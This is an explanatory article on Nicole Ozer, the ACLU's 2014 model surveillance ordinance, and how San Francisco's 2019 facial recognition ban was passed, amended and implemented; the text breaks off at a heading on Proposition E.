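# Nicole Ozer and San Francisco's 2019 ban on government facial recognition

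## Nicole Ozer, the ACLU's model ordinance and her part in the San Francisco law

In 2019 San Francisco became the first city in the United States to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban is one subsection of the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, added to the Administrative Code as Chapter 19B. City departments may still use other surveillance technology, such as license plate readers and camera networks, if the Board first approves a written policy on its use. The law binds only the city. Companies and private residents may still use facial recognition, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* when the Board voted that May.

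The ordinance defines facial recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from the face. Verifying means checking one face against one record, as when a phone confirms that the person holding it is its owner. Identifying means searching many records for one face, as when police run a frame of street-camera footage against a database of booking photographs and get back the closest matches. In both cases, the software converts each image to a set of numbers and scores how alike two sets are, and someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. A mistake in verification may lock a person out of a phone, but a mistake in a search can send the police after the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) uses the term "face surveillance" for government use of the technology to identify or track people.

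Nicole Ozer, a lawyer, ran the ACLU program whose staff helped draft the ordinance. According to her biography at UC Law San Francisco, the ACLU of Northern California hired her in 2004 to build its Technology and Civil Liberties Program, which she directed until 2025. She then launched a center for constitutional democracy at the law school. Since June 2026 she has been executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported the San Francisco bill. She also led the effort to pass the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a state law that requires government agencies to get a warrant before they search devices or demand people's messages and location data from technology companies. Her work on local surveillance began with street cameras.

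### From street cameras to a model ordinance

Mark Schlosberg, then the affiliate's police practices policy director, and Ozer surveyed 131 California jurisdictions through public records requests for *Under the Watchful Eye* (2007). They found that 37 cities had some kind of video surveillance program. Eighteen had significant programs covering public streets and plazas, and ten more jurisdictions were considering such programs. Only 11 police departments had policies that purported to regulate the cameras, and no jurisdiction had comprehensively evaluated whether the cameras worked.

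In the 2007 report, Schlosberg and Ozer described facial recognition as a danger close at hand. Few local agencies used it yet, they wrote, because it was expensive and technically limited and because governments did not hold digital photographs of most people. They expected that last obstacle to disappear because the Real ID Act, a 2005 federal law, would create a national collection of driver's license photographs. They also reported that the Los Angeles police had been field-testing face recognition software in November 2006. They warned that once a city combined its cameras with face and eye scans, officials could identify people walking down a street, attending a political rally or entering a doctor's office. They urged cities to pause, and to spend instead on street lighting, foot patrols and community policing.

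The complaint about missing rules reached San Francisco's law through a model ordinance that the ACLU of California, the joint name of the state's affiliates, published in November 2014. The ordinance is the appendix to *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance*, a guide for local officials and residents. The guide lists seven authors: Chris Conley, Matthew Cagle, Peter Bibring, Jessica Farris, Linda Lye, Mitra Ebadolahi and, last, Ozer. Ozer and Bibring, the police practices director, signed the introduction. They wrote it after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance and the police use of military equipment against protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, but much of the guide's material comes from California. San Jose's police had bought a drone without public debate, and Oakland had tried to turn a port security project into a citywide surveillance network. In San Francisco,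 cameras installed from 2005 to deter violent crime had led to charges against six suspects in about three years, and police had held an innocent woman at gunpoint after a license plate reader's error.

The guide's central demand is that residents and elected officials debate a technology before a department applies for a grant to buy it, because by the time the money arrives the decision has in effect been made. At the launch, the ACLU of California reported that the state's cities and counties had spent more than $60 million on surveillance technology, and that only five of the 90 communities it studied had held a public debate each time they introduced it. In the same announcement, Ozer accused local police of using federal money to "sidestep the normal oversight process". The figures came from a review of thousands of public records between June and November 2014, which the ACLU of California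 (2015) later wrote up for state policymakers.

The launch announcement said Supervisor John Avalos planned to introduce the model ordinance in San Francisco "in the coming weeks" and Supervisor Joe Simitian would do so in Santa Clara County. Simitian's ordinance took about eighteen months, and his board passed it 5–0 on June 7, 2016. Palo Alto Online's *County cracks down on police surveillance technology* (2016) reported that people hailed it as the first of its kind in the country. The ordinance also covered the sheriff and the district attorney, according to Santa Clara County's *Cutting-edge surveillance ordinance approved for County of Santa Clara*.

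No readily available record shows that Avalos introduced his planned ordinance or that it came to a vote. He left the Board in January 2017, according to the dates in Surf Wiki's *John Avalos*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. His successor, Ahsha Safaí, became one of the sponsors of the 2019 law. In the meantime, Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto and the regional transit agency BART had all passed ordinances like Santa Clara's. Besides the ACLU, Brian Hofer, chairman of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, helped draft each of them, according to the Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper.

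### The 2014 model beside the 2019 law

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the text the city enacted, follows the ACLU's model ordinance closely in structure and often in wording.

| | 2014 model ordinance | 2019 San Francisco ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance technology | Electronic devices and systems used, designed or primarily intended to collect or process audio, visual, location, "olfactory" or similar information that someone can tie to a person or group | The same core, plus software and "biometric" information; a list of examples; a long list of exemptions, from office printers to police dispatch systems |
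| Acts that need approval | Seeking funds; acquiring; using for a new purpose, in a new manner or in a new place; agreeing with an outside body to acquire, share or use the technology or its information | The same acts, with borrowing added, and a separate entry for agreements under which an outsider regularly supplies surveillance data |
| Impact report | How the technology works; purpose; locations and crime statistics; effect on civil liberties; costs | The same five items, plus any outside vendor's continuing role in handling the data and the experience of other governments |
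| Benefits test | Legislators may approve only if benefits outweigh costs and the proposal safeguards civil rights and liberties | The same test, plus a finding that uses will not rest on discriminatory factors or have a disparate impact |
| Right to sue | Any person may seek a court order; a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees | The same, but only against the City, which must first get written notice and 30 days to correct the violation |

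The resemblance is too close for coincidence. Both texts call for "informed public debate as early as possible", and both use the word "olfactory", which two drafters would not choose independently. In February 2019, the Tenth Amendment Center, which backed the bill, traced the bill's language to ACLU model legislation and described it as part of Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), the national campaign for local laws of this type. So San Francisco's drafters may have worked from the 2014 text, a later national version, or both.

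Some of San Francisco's changes to the model made the law stronger, adding a disparate-impact finding and a duty to report what other governments have learned about a product, including its failures. Other changes loosened it. Under the model, legislators "shall only approve" a technology that passes the benefits test, whereas the San Francisco text declares it "the policy of the Board" to do so, which reads as less binding. The model required approval for any agreement to get information from someone else's equipment. San Francisco's version requires approval for agreements to receive data regularly but leaves departments largely free to accept occasional recordings from private cameras. The model also made willful violations by individuals punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail or both. San Francisco's draft had a misdemeanor clause, but the renumbering of the paragraphs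 around it suggests that it was removed before passage.

The model ordinance does not ban facial recognition or any other technology. The guide's first sentence lists facial recognition, drones and license plate readers as technologies that communities were considering, and the model would have subjected all of them to the same procedure. A city council could have approved facial recognition if it judged the benefits greater than the costs. San Francisco's ban, however, applies "notwithstanding" the rest of Chapter 19B, so no impact report or use policy can allow the technology.

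### The campaign against Rekognition

The most likely source of the ban is a campaign that Ozer's program began in 2018 against Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) describes how the campaign started. That spring, her team published a public records investigation showing that Amazon was marketing the product to law enforcement as a tool of mass surveillance. More than 85 racial justice, faith, civil rights and immigrants' rights groups quickly joined a coalition against it. They pressed Amazon to stop selling to the police, and Amazon employees wrote to the company with the same demand.

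Later in 2018 the ACLU of Northern California tested Rekognition on Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people in a database of booking photographs. People of color made up 39 percent of the false matches but only 19 percent of Congress, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *SUPPORT for the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance* (2019), a letter from 25 organizations endorsing the San Francisco bill. This test does not give an error rate for police work, where the photographs and settings will differ. The signatories opposed face surveillance "regardless of its accuracy", arguing that a city could add it to existing cameras "with the flip of a switch" and follow residents across town. Schlosberg and Ozer had given a similar warning in 2007.

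Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who introduced the bill, tied the ban to this criticism. His fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*, attributes the ban to concerns among civil rights groups, members of Congress, shareholders and technology workers. That description fits the people then arguing with Amazon, though the sheet does not name the company. Peskin presented the wider ordinance as a way to carry out his own "Privacy First Policy", Proposition B, which San Francisco's voters had approved in November 2018.

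### Ozer's own part

Ozer made the most direct claim about authorship in a January 2024 interview, published as *Nicole Ozer*, with Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society. "Our California ACLU team drafted and helped pass" the San Francisco prohibition, she said, adding that the ACLU's work on face surveillance had started in her team. She did not say that she wrote the text herself.

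In the same interview she mentioned a sabbatical in 2019. According to her ACLU of Northern California biography, *Nicole Ozer*, she took it in the spring, as a visiting researcher at Berkeley Law and a fellow at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. She studied how advocacy groups and their funders could work together better. The bill went through committee and came to its votes during those months. Peskin had introduced it by February, so her leave does not rule out a part in the earlier drafting, though nothing published so far documents one.

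The Los Angeles Times reported that Matt Cagle, an attorney in Ozer's program, "helped draft the law", and when the Board's Rules Committee approved the bill in May, the ACLU of Northern California issued its statement in Cagle's name. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, an early version of the bill that the ACLU posted on its website, lists Peskin as the only sponsor. The coalition's letter lists organizations but no individuals. The ACLU of Northern California's own history of the campaign, *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*, credits an alliance "spearheaded by the ACLU" and mentions no ACLU staff.

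There is no known testimony, letter or public statement by Ozer on the San Francisco bill. This is a little surprising, because she had spoken for the ACLU on such laws before, at the launch of the ACLU's model ordinance in 2014 and in a statement that the ACLU of Northern California released under her name, apparently in 2018 and about Oakland's ordinance. Her sabbatical is the obvious explanation. She may still have advised colleagues or spoken to supervisors in private, but there is no evidence of it.

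How much credit Ozer deserves therefore depends on the kind of work. There is good evidence that she designed the approach. She co-wrote the 2007 survey and the 2014 model, and the ACLU biography credits her with designing the reform strategies "now called CCOPS". An employer's biography is likely to be favorable, and six other people share the guide's byline, but the dates and the matching language support the claim. She certainly built and led the team, though she was away from it while the Board deliberated. The available evidence suggests that Cagle, unnamed colleagues and Peskin's office wrote the San Francisco text, working from a model that Cagle had also co-written. Others did the visible lobbying in 2019.

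### Her later account of the campaign

Since 2024 Ozer has written about San Francisco mostly as part of a larger campaign. In the ACLU of Northern California's guide *Seeing Through Surveillance* (2024), she, Cagle and a third author claim that dozens of communities had used the 2014 model to pass laws, some of which prohibit face surveillance. In her 2025 paper, Ozer treats the campaign as a case of "integrated advocacy", her term for planning lawsuits, legislation, pressure on companies and community organizing together so that a gain in one helps the others. She counts herself among the people who developed and led the campaign, and credits it with twenty local bans, state laws, and decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to suspend sales. Elsewhere in the paper she refers to "dozens" of local laws rather than twenty bans. She does not try to separate what the campaign caused from what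 cities and companies might have done anyway.

She is less pleased with the movement around it, arguing that public interest groups have become better at forming alliances and acting on plans but remain "woefully weak" at telling a story that can compete with those of government and industry. One industry story she points to is that new technology is inevitable. She cites the face surveillance campaign as a counterexample because it won support for refusing a technology outright.

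Her recent writing also emphasizes prohibition more than the 2014 model did. The paper's main historical argument is that American privacy law went wrong in the 1970s, when legislators settled for procedural safeguards instead of firm limits on what anyone may collect. She mainly criticizes consent notices on commercial websites, and she does not disown the approval procedures she helped design. But those are procedural safeguards too, and she presents the bans as the successes. Her article for the American Federation of Teachers' magazine, *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age* (2026), does not mention San Francisco. She writes there that some uses of AI must be "off the table completely", and that face and other biometric surveillance is an important place to start.

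## How the bill passed: the coalition, the opponents and the amendments

Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance in January 2019. Conversations about it began in April 2017, when a citizens' coalition from across the bay approached his office, according to Oakland Privacy's *San Francisco Approves Oversight of Surveillance Tech* (2019). State senator Jerry Hill had also tried to make every municipality in California adopt policies for its surveillance technology. Peskin told his colleagues that law enforcement lobbying had stopped Hill's bill, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' captioned transcript of its May 14 meeting (2019).

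### Five votes and two ordinances

The bill went first to the Rules Committee, which heard it on April 15, April 22 and May 6. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 13 speakers for the bill and one against at the first hearing. By May 6 the opponents had organized, and 12 people spoke against the bill and nine for it. These tallies are rough, because the clerk apparently listed Nathan Sheard of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) as neutral in May, though he had supported the bill at both April hearings. All three supervisors on the committee, Hillary Ronen, Shamann Walton and Gordon Mar, then voted to recommend the amended bill.

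A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes of the full Board, a first reading and a final passage. The bill passed its first reading 8–1 on May 14, with Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, voting no. Ronen and Walton were absent, but both were co-sponsors, so EFF judged that the bill had enough support to survive a veto. Both were back on May 21, when the Board passed the bill 10–1, with Stefani again the only opponent. It became Ordinance 103-19.

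At the same meeting, Peskin had the file duplicated. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors changed two lines in the copy, replacing "Clerk of the Board" with "COIT", the city's Committee on Information Technology, and passed it on first reading by 10–1. The Board gave it final passage on June 4, also by 10–1, according to the minutes of the two meetings. The copy became Ordinance 107-19.

The published minutes give no reason for the duplicate, but the texts suggest it was a correction. On May 14 Peskin told the Board that one of his amendments would let COIT, instead of the clerk, extend the deadline for departments to submit policies on equipment they already owned. But the amendment the Board adopted that day replaced the clerk with COIT only in a later passage, about annual reports. The clerk was still in charge of the deadline, and the duplicate fixed those lines. Amending the original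 on May 21 would probably have required another first reading. With a duplicate, the Board could pass the ban that afternoon and the correction two weeks later. The ban is the same in both ordinances.

Mayor London Breed neither signed nor vetoed Ordinance 107-19, although EFF had asked its members to urge her to sign. The June 14 certificate that the Board of Supervisors attached to the law records that it became effective without her approval.

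Some press coverage is unreliable on these points. Security Magazine's *San Francisco May Ban the Use of Facial Recognition* (2019), published on May 7, attributed the committee's unanimous vote to the Board, which had not yet voted. *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* (Burt, 2019) gave the correct date and vote count but wrongly reported that the law banned license plate readers, which departments could keep with the Board's approval.

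### The coalition

Twenty-five organizations signed the letter of support for the bill. By May 14 the coalition had grown to 27, according to the list in ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. Most worked on civil rights, racial justice, immigration, homelessness or LGBTQ issues. They included the Council on American-Islamic Relations, Color of Change, the Transgender Law Center and a committee of the city's public defenders. The coalition also included both the local Democratic Socialists and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power.

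A few groups did most of the visible work on the bill. The ACLU, whose staff had helped draft the text, put out the coalition's statements and sent attorney Matt Cagle to speak at the May 6 hearing. Sheard spoke for EFF. Tracy Rosenberg, co-coordinator of Oakland Privacy, testified on April 15, as did Brian Hofer of the advocacy group Secure Justice, who had helped draft the region's earlier surveillance laws. On May 14 Peskin thanked the ACLU of Northern California and Secure Justice, calling them "instrumental" in advancing these policies in the city and the Bay Area. He credited his own staff with "all of the heavy lifting" and named no individual outside City Hall.

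The coalition also had a poll, which Peskin attributed to the ACLU. He said that 75 percent of voters, statewide and locally, wanted a public debate and a vote before government obtained surveillance technology. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement on Unanimous Vote to Advance San Francisco Surveillance Oversight Law* put the figure at more than three quarters of likely 2020 voters, in both the Bay Area and California. Neither Peskin nor the ACLU gave the polling firm, the sample size or the wording of the question, and wording matters a good deal when an advocacy group pays for a poll. The figure concerns the approval rules and is fair evidence that they were popular. The poll is weak evidence that the ban was popular, because on facial recognition the ACLU said only that voters "strongly believe" the government should not be able to track people by their faces, and gave no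 percentage.

### Denise Green's stop

The best-known local story in the debate involved an automated license plate reader rather than facial recognition. The reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as a stolen car, and six San Francisco officers forced her out of it and onto her knees at gunpoint. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, dated the stop to 2014 and wrote that it began a rethinking of city policy that the Board's vote completed. The ACLU of Northern California's history of the campaign places what is evidently the same incident in the 2000s, without naming Green. The earlier date fits better because a federal appeals court ruled in her lawsuit in 2014.

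Mehrotra's account probably gives Green's case too much weight. The ACLU had used it since 2014 as an argument for oversight, but Peskin did not mention Green when he presented the bill to the Board. Her case is a good argument for a use policy that spells out what an officer must check before acting on a computer's match, but it does not bear directly on a ban. It applies to facial recognition by analogy, since a false face match could lead to the same kind of stop.

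### Two arguments for a ban

Peskin conceded on May 14 that the bill's name was something of a misnomer, because the bill would stop only one technology. He said he had come to see security cameras as important and had asked the day before for more of them in Chinatown. He gave two reasons for treating facial recognition differently.

One of his reasons was that the technology made errors. He cited the ACLU's test of Amazon's software on members of Congress and said experts had found that the technology misidentified women and people of color at disproportionately high rates. His other reason was that the technology would be "uniquely dangerous and oppressive" even if it worked perfectly, because people cannot hide or change their faces. EFF made both arguments too. It wrote that if developers fixed the errors, governments could soon track people in real time as they went to worship, met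 romantic partners or joined protests, and whole communities would in effect stand in a permanent police lineup.

As developers reduce errors and close the gaps in accuracy between groups, the argument about misidentification weakens and the other argument grows stronger. The ACLU's 2018 test cannot show how products sold in 2026 perform. Misidentification remains a concern, though, because a search compares one face with every record in a database, so rare mistakes add up. Software that wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million would still produce an average of one false match each time police searched a million photographs of other people.

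The objection that facial recognition lets the government track people gets stronger as the technology becomes more accurate, since a system that often loses or confuses people is a poor tool for following them. This objection is strongest against live identification across a network of cameras and weaker against a single search for the name of a robbery suspect caught on video. The ordinance forbids both. The coalition argued that a city that owned the software for one purpose could easily use it for the other, so banning the software itself was the only dependable limit.

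Peskin cited the mass surveillance of minorities in western China as an example of accurate facial recognition in use. This was the least persuasive part of his case. The example shows what the technology can do for a government that has decided to track a minority, but San Francisco's police answer to courts and elected officials, and Peskin offered no evidence that they planned anything similar. He could have used local history instead. According to the ACLU of Northern California, the city's police had built up files on more than 100,000 San Franciscans by 1975, including civil rights demonstrators, union members and students.

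### The objections

On May 14, supervisors debated how the approval rules might burden the police, the transit system and other agencies, but they did not debate the ban itself, the public broadcaster KQED reported.

Stefani led the questioning. She agreed that surveillance abuse needed a response and that the dangers of facial recognition deserved discussion, but pointed out that Santa Clara County had chosen oversight without a ban. She asked how many policies departments would have to write, who would write them and whether officers would have to leave patrol to do it. Her concern about workload was reasonable, since Greg McEachern, a police commander, estimated that the department would need two to four full-time employees over the next year and beyond. *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the technology-industry group sf.citi to its members, noted that the city's budget analyst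 had nevertheless found no fiscal impact. Peskin answered that nobody knew how many policies the city would need because nobody knew what equipment departments had, and that this was the reason for the law. He had given COIT a central role so that departments could work from common standards.

Stefani also asked about safety on the city's buses. The transit agency's chief security officer replied that riders and drivers would be less safe if the agency had to shut off thousands of cameras because the Board rejected its policy. Peskin thought this far-fetched. He said the Board would approve a policy under which the agency kept footage for 90 days and shared it with police and public defenders, but might balk if the agency wanted to sell footage to outside companies. Stefani was not willing to assume the Board would be reasonable. KQED quoted her as saying, "I worry about politicizing these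 decisions."

Supervisor Vallie Brown asked whether the bill would stop the city from sharing data with state and federal law enforcement. Jon Givner, a deputy city attorney, said it would not, and that the Board would decide the matter in each use policy. This left open a problem that Peskin himself had raised, that immigration authorities used cities' license plate data to find people to deport.

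The most active critic outside City Hall was Stop Crime SF, a neighborhood group with more than 500 members. In its *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), the group accepted that the technology had problems and that the city should not use it yet. But it wanted a moratorium instead of a ban, because the software would improve and might then help find missing children, people with dementia and victims of sex trafficking. Before the vote, the group asked for a clause that would end the law after one year unless the Board renewed it, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*.

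This is a good reply to the argument from error, but it doesn't address the argument from tracking. The gap between the two positions was also narrower in practice than it looks, because the Board can repeal a ban like Peskin's by ordinance whenever it likes. The difference is that under a moratorium or a one-year limit, facial recognition becomes available again if supervisors do nothing, while under a ban someone must first persuade a majority to allow it.

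Stop Crime SF also wanted an exemption for large public events such as the Pride and Lunar New Year parades, arguing that terrorists might target a city known not to use the technology. The group offered no evidence that facial recognition had prevented such an attack. The coalition considered parades close to the worst place for an exemption, because its members most feared the technology being used to identify everyone at a political or cultural gathering. The Harvey Milk LGBTQ Democratic Club was among the ban's supporters.

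Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the law was too extreme to be a model and that he would be surprised if many other cities followed, according to ITIF's *San Francisco May Ban Police, City Use of Facial Recognition* (2019). In a statement that KQED reported, the foundation also argued that advanced technology made it cheaper and faster for police to find suspects. Ozer later counted twenty local bans, more than Castro seemed to expect but still a tiny share of American cities.

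The police department negotiated over the bill's text. Its chief, Bill Scott, asked for more time to submit policies, and the department wanted 60 days instead of 45 to report on emergency uses of surveillance technology. Peskin accepted both requests, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors transcript of May 14. The officers' union, the San Francisco Police Officers Association, did not attend the committee hearing that Biometric Update covered, but it emailed supporters a form letter to send to supervisors. The letter complained of excessive bureaucracy and too little consultation with people who work in security, and it endorsed Stop Crime SF's amendments. Peskin said he had received many identical copies. He also said more than once that the city could have "good policing without a police state".

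### What the objections changed

Peskin boasted that his bill had gone through more hearings and amendments than most. Comparing the early draft with the committee's May 6 amended version, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), and then with the final law shows which objections changed the bill.

| | Early draft | May 6 version | Ordinance 107-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
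| Footage from private cameras | No clause | Departments may receive and use it; a regular supply under an agreement needs an approved policy | Same as May 6 |
| Accidental receipt of facial recognition results | No exception | No violation if the department did not ask for the results and logs them in its annual report | Same as May 6 |
| Airport and port | No exception | The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities there | Same as May 6 |
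| Equipment already in use | Policy due in 120 days; use must stop if the Board has not approved it 180 days after submission | Same cutoff; repeated extensions possible; public inventory due in 60 days | Policy due in 180 days; use may continue until the Board's ordinance on it takes effect |
| Criminal penalty | Misdemeanor for knowing misuse | Apparently removed | None, apparently |

The clause on private footage was a response to Stop Crime SF. The early draft required approval for any agreement with an outsider to "acquire, share, or otherwise use" surveillance technology, and a cautious officer might have wondered whether that covered a shopkeeper's recording of a burglary. The group took credit for getting the word "use" into the new clause, which made clear that police could act on such video as well as accept it. The ban still prohibits police from asking a shop to run its video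 through facial recognition and pass on the name.

The exception for accidental receipt protects a department that opens a file from another agency and finds a facial recognition match inside. It depends on what the department requested, which is hard for outsiders to check, and the log in the annual report is the only check in the text. The airport and port exception is narrower than the one Stop Crime SF sought, which would have exempted both facilities entirely, as well as the baseball stadium. The adopted exception lifts only the ban, and only where federal rules apply, so the approval procedure still covers the city's other surveillance technology there.

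The last change was the most important. Under the early draft and the May 6 version, a department lost the use of its cameras or plate readers if the Board failed to approve a policy in time. Stop Crime SF called this a dangerous loophole, and Stefani and the police asked Peskin to remove it. He did so on May 14, in one of several amendments that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors listed in that day's minutes. The objection was reasonable, since a busy Board could have shut off the bus cameras by not voting in time. But after the amendment, a department that was slow to submit a policy could keep using its equipment in the meantime, and COIT could extend the deadline by up to 90 days at a time, with no stated limit on the number of extensions. Stefani had asked for this change and got it, along with the longer deadline, but she still voted no.

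The criminal penalty was removed with less notice. Renumbering in the May 6 version suggests that the misdemeanor clause had been deleted by then, although it still appears in electronic copies of the later texts because they have lost their strikethrough formatting. The May 6 minutes do not list the deletion among that day's changes, so the committee may have made it on April 22. Without the clause, enforcement depends on civil lawsuits against the city.

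Several amendments made the bill stricter. They added the public inventory and the rule on regular supplies of outside data. They also required the district attorney and the sheriff, who could already claim an exemption for investigations, to name the technology in a public document. The committee removed a broad exemption for equipment that monitors city employees at work, though the Board then allowed such equipment in internal investigations. Other changes made the bill less strict. For example, the early draft stated that the city controller, who audits departments each year, "shall" recommend changes to their policies, and this became "may".

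One supervisor, unnamed in the captions of the May 14 debate, thought the last amendments might shift the balance toward the departments but voted for the bill anyway. The supervisor predicted that the Board would be "chasing after some of these departments over the next few years" to find out what technology they had.

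## How the approval rules work and how they have been followed

The supervisor's prediction was right. Departments fell years behind, partly because the approval procedure requires a lot of work and partly because nobody at City Hall is responsible for enforcing it.

### What needs approval

The ordinance defines surveillance technology broadly. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' list of examples includes street cameras, license plate readers, gunshot detectors, software that forecasts crime, and devices that imitate a cell tower to detect nearby phones. The definition also covers some ordinary office software, because the test is whether the information could identify someone, regardless of whether anyone intends to watch them.

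Fifteen exemptions narrowed the approval rules. They covered office computers and telephones, permit and personnel databases, firewalls, building-entry systems, traffic-light controls, medical equipment and simple handheld cameras. Exemptions specific to the police covered dispatch and records systems and recordings in interview rooms and holding cells.

A department needs an approved use policy before it seeks money for surveillance technology, acquires or borrows it, uses it in a new way or place, or arranges with outsiders to share it or supply its data. Once a policy is in place, the department can buy more equipment that complies with it without seeking approval again. The San Francisco Office of Contract Administration's *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* requires a department buying anything with a surveillance component to show city purchasing staff either that an exemption applies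 or that the Board has approved a policy.

### From impact report to vote

Under the 2019 procedure, a department first sent COIT an impact report on the technology. COIT then drafted the use policy, held a public hearing and recommended that the Board adopt, change or reject the policy. In its 2025 audit of the ordinance, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, the San Francisco Controller's Office described a more automated process, in which the department answers questions in a digital toolkit that generates first drafts of the impact report and the policy.

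A use policy must cover twelve subjects, including permitted and forbidden uses, the job titles of people with access, how long the department keeps data, who else may receive it, and how criminal defendants can get it. The department posts the policy and the impact report online at least 30 days before the Board considers them. The Board then applies the benefits test, including the added finding on discrimination and disparate impact. The Board approves a policy by ordinance, which needs two votes and goes to the mayor. After approval, the department had to report to the Board on each technology every year, and the Controller had to audit the whole system annually.

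### The library's computers

In June 2022 COIT reviewed the software that San Francisco's public libraries use to manage their computers and printers. Visitors reserve a computer and log in with a library card number. The software checks the number against the library's patron database, limits the session and links any print jobs to the visitor's card number and PIN. The library filed a *Surveillance Impact Report* (2022) for this system, as the police would for a drone.

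The San Francisco Public Library's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2022) for its computer-booking and printing system runs to about eleven pages. It lists the officials who may see usage reports, from the City Librarian down, and sets penalties for staff who misuse the system: counseling, then a three-month suspension from using it, then a ban. Some passages plainly came from a template, because they concern video, which has little to do with booking computers or printing. They forbid staff to use automated systems to "scan footage" for people of a particular race or religion and require them to "scrub faces" before sharing data. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2022) took up the policy in Ordinance 220-22, which listed the system among at least seven kinds of technology.

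Critics of the ordinance complain that low-risk tools get the same scrutiny as drones, and they are right about the paperwork. The Board saves time by bundling policies into one ordinance, but someone still has to write each policy and take it through a hearing.

The booking system is less harmless than it sounds, though, because selected staff can retrieve a print job for up to 24 hours before the system deletes it, and the library's policy acknowledges that people print tax returns and medical records. The policy protects those documents from public records requests, but it also allows the library to share data when law enforcement "requires" it for an investigation, and that clause doesn't say whether police need a warrant. A hearing is a good place to question such a broad exception.

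The critics have a stronger case with the library's visitor counters. These use cameras to count people entering all 28 branches, but the system stores totals, not video, according to the San Francisco Public Library's *SFPL Sensource Patron Counter System Surveillance Technology Policy* (2024). It is hard to justify requiring a full policy for such a system, as long as someone has checked that it only counts people.

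### Emergencies, exemptions and lawsuits

A department may skip the procedure in an emergency that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must stop using the technology when the emergency ends or after seven days, whichever comes first. It must also discard any data not needed for an ongoing investigation, unless a court or another law requires the department to keep it. The department must report to the Board within 60 days.

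The District Attorney and the Sheriff can each exempt their office from the approval rules by certifying in writing to the Controller that it needs a particular technology to investigate or prosecute, and explaining how the rules would obstruct that work. If giving the explanation would itself obstruct the work, the official can declare that instead. The Board may hold a hearing and ask the official to attend, but the ordinance gives it no power to refuse the exemption.

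The District Attorney and the Sheriff can exempt technologies because California treats both offices as county functions and bars cities from interfering with their investigations and prosecutions, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office. The auditors found that the District Attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the Sheriff 22. Both lists include facial recognition software, because an exempt office falls outside the ordinance's definition of a department and therefore outside the ban. The exemptions can look arbitrary, since the Sheriff may use GPS trackers without a policy while the police and probation departments need one for them.

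Otherwise, enforcement depends on residents, who may sue once the city has had 30 days to correct a violation. A court can order the city to comply and to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, but the ordinance does not provide for damages.

### What the auditors found

Departments had until August 29, 2019, to list their surveillance technology and until late December to submit policies for what they already owned. COIT granted one 90-day extension and then stopped formally granting them, although departments clearly could not meet the deadline. The Board adopted its first policy in July 2021, and the city had 53 by August 2024.

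That left 31 technologies without an approved policy, all in use by the city since before the law passed. The police owned 22 of them, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The police did have policies for some of their more contentious equipment, such as license plate readers, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras, so the backlog does not mean they ignored the law altogether. COIT blamed the backlog on a staff shortage, the time needed for legal review and the pandemic.

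The staffing excuse is believable. COIT assigned one full-time employee to run the system, while San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team. COIT received no extra money for the work, which is the main reason the budget analyst's 2019 finding of no fiscal impact turned out to be true.

The auditors checked whether departments followed the steps by examining one technology from each of 11 departments, half of the 22 with approved policies. They also reviewed the annual reports for 2022 and 2023 for one technology from each of 12 departments. They chose both samples for convenience, not at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate a citywide compliance rate. The results also reflect the rules as they stood before the 2024 changes.

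Most departments in the first group missed some of the required steps. The auditors thought this did little harm because the ordinary legislative process already puts draft ordinances online and gives the public a chance to comment. They worried more about the annual reports. All 12 departments filed on time, but some reports were nearly empty. The Fire Department wrote only that its drone "technology has been used according to policy." The homelessness department wrote that its security camera had been effective but gave no evidence.

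The auditors' comparison of gunshot detectors shows what a useful report would contain. The San Francisco police reported how many alerts their system produced, but not how many were correct. San Jose checked its alerts for most of 2023 and classed 64 percent as real gunfire and 19 percent as false alarms. False alarms fell from about a third of alerts before early July to about 6 percent afterwards. A legislator could use those figures to decide whether to keep paying for the system. Without such figures, San Francisco's supervisors could not tell whether theirs worked.

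Nobody tracked emergency use centrally, so the auditors could review only the reports that departments had posted online. They found six, all from the police. Four were on time, one was 8 days late and another was 45 days late. Similarly, the public learns of complaints only if the department accused of a violation discloses them.

Officers also do not always follow an approved policy. Gazetteer SF's *The SFPD Technicality That May Bring a Flock to Your Street* reports that a police audit found 299 illegal searches of the department's license plate database in one year. The department deserves credit for checking and publishing the number. But San Francisco has no equivalent of San Jose's privacy office, which is outside the police department and reviews the access logs for license plate readers.

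### Proposition E

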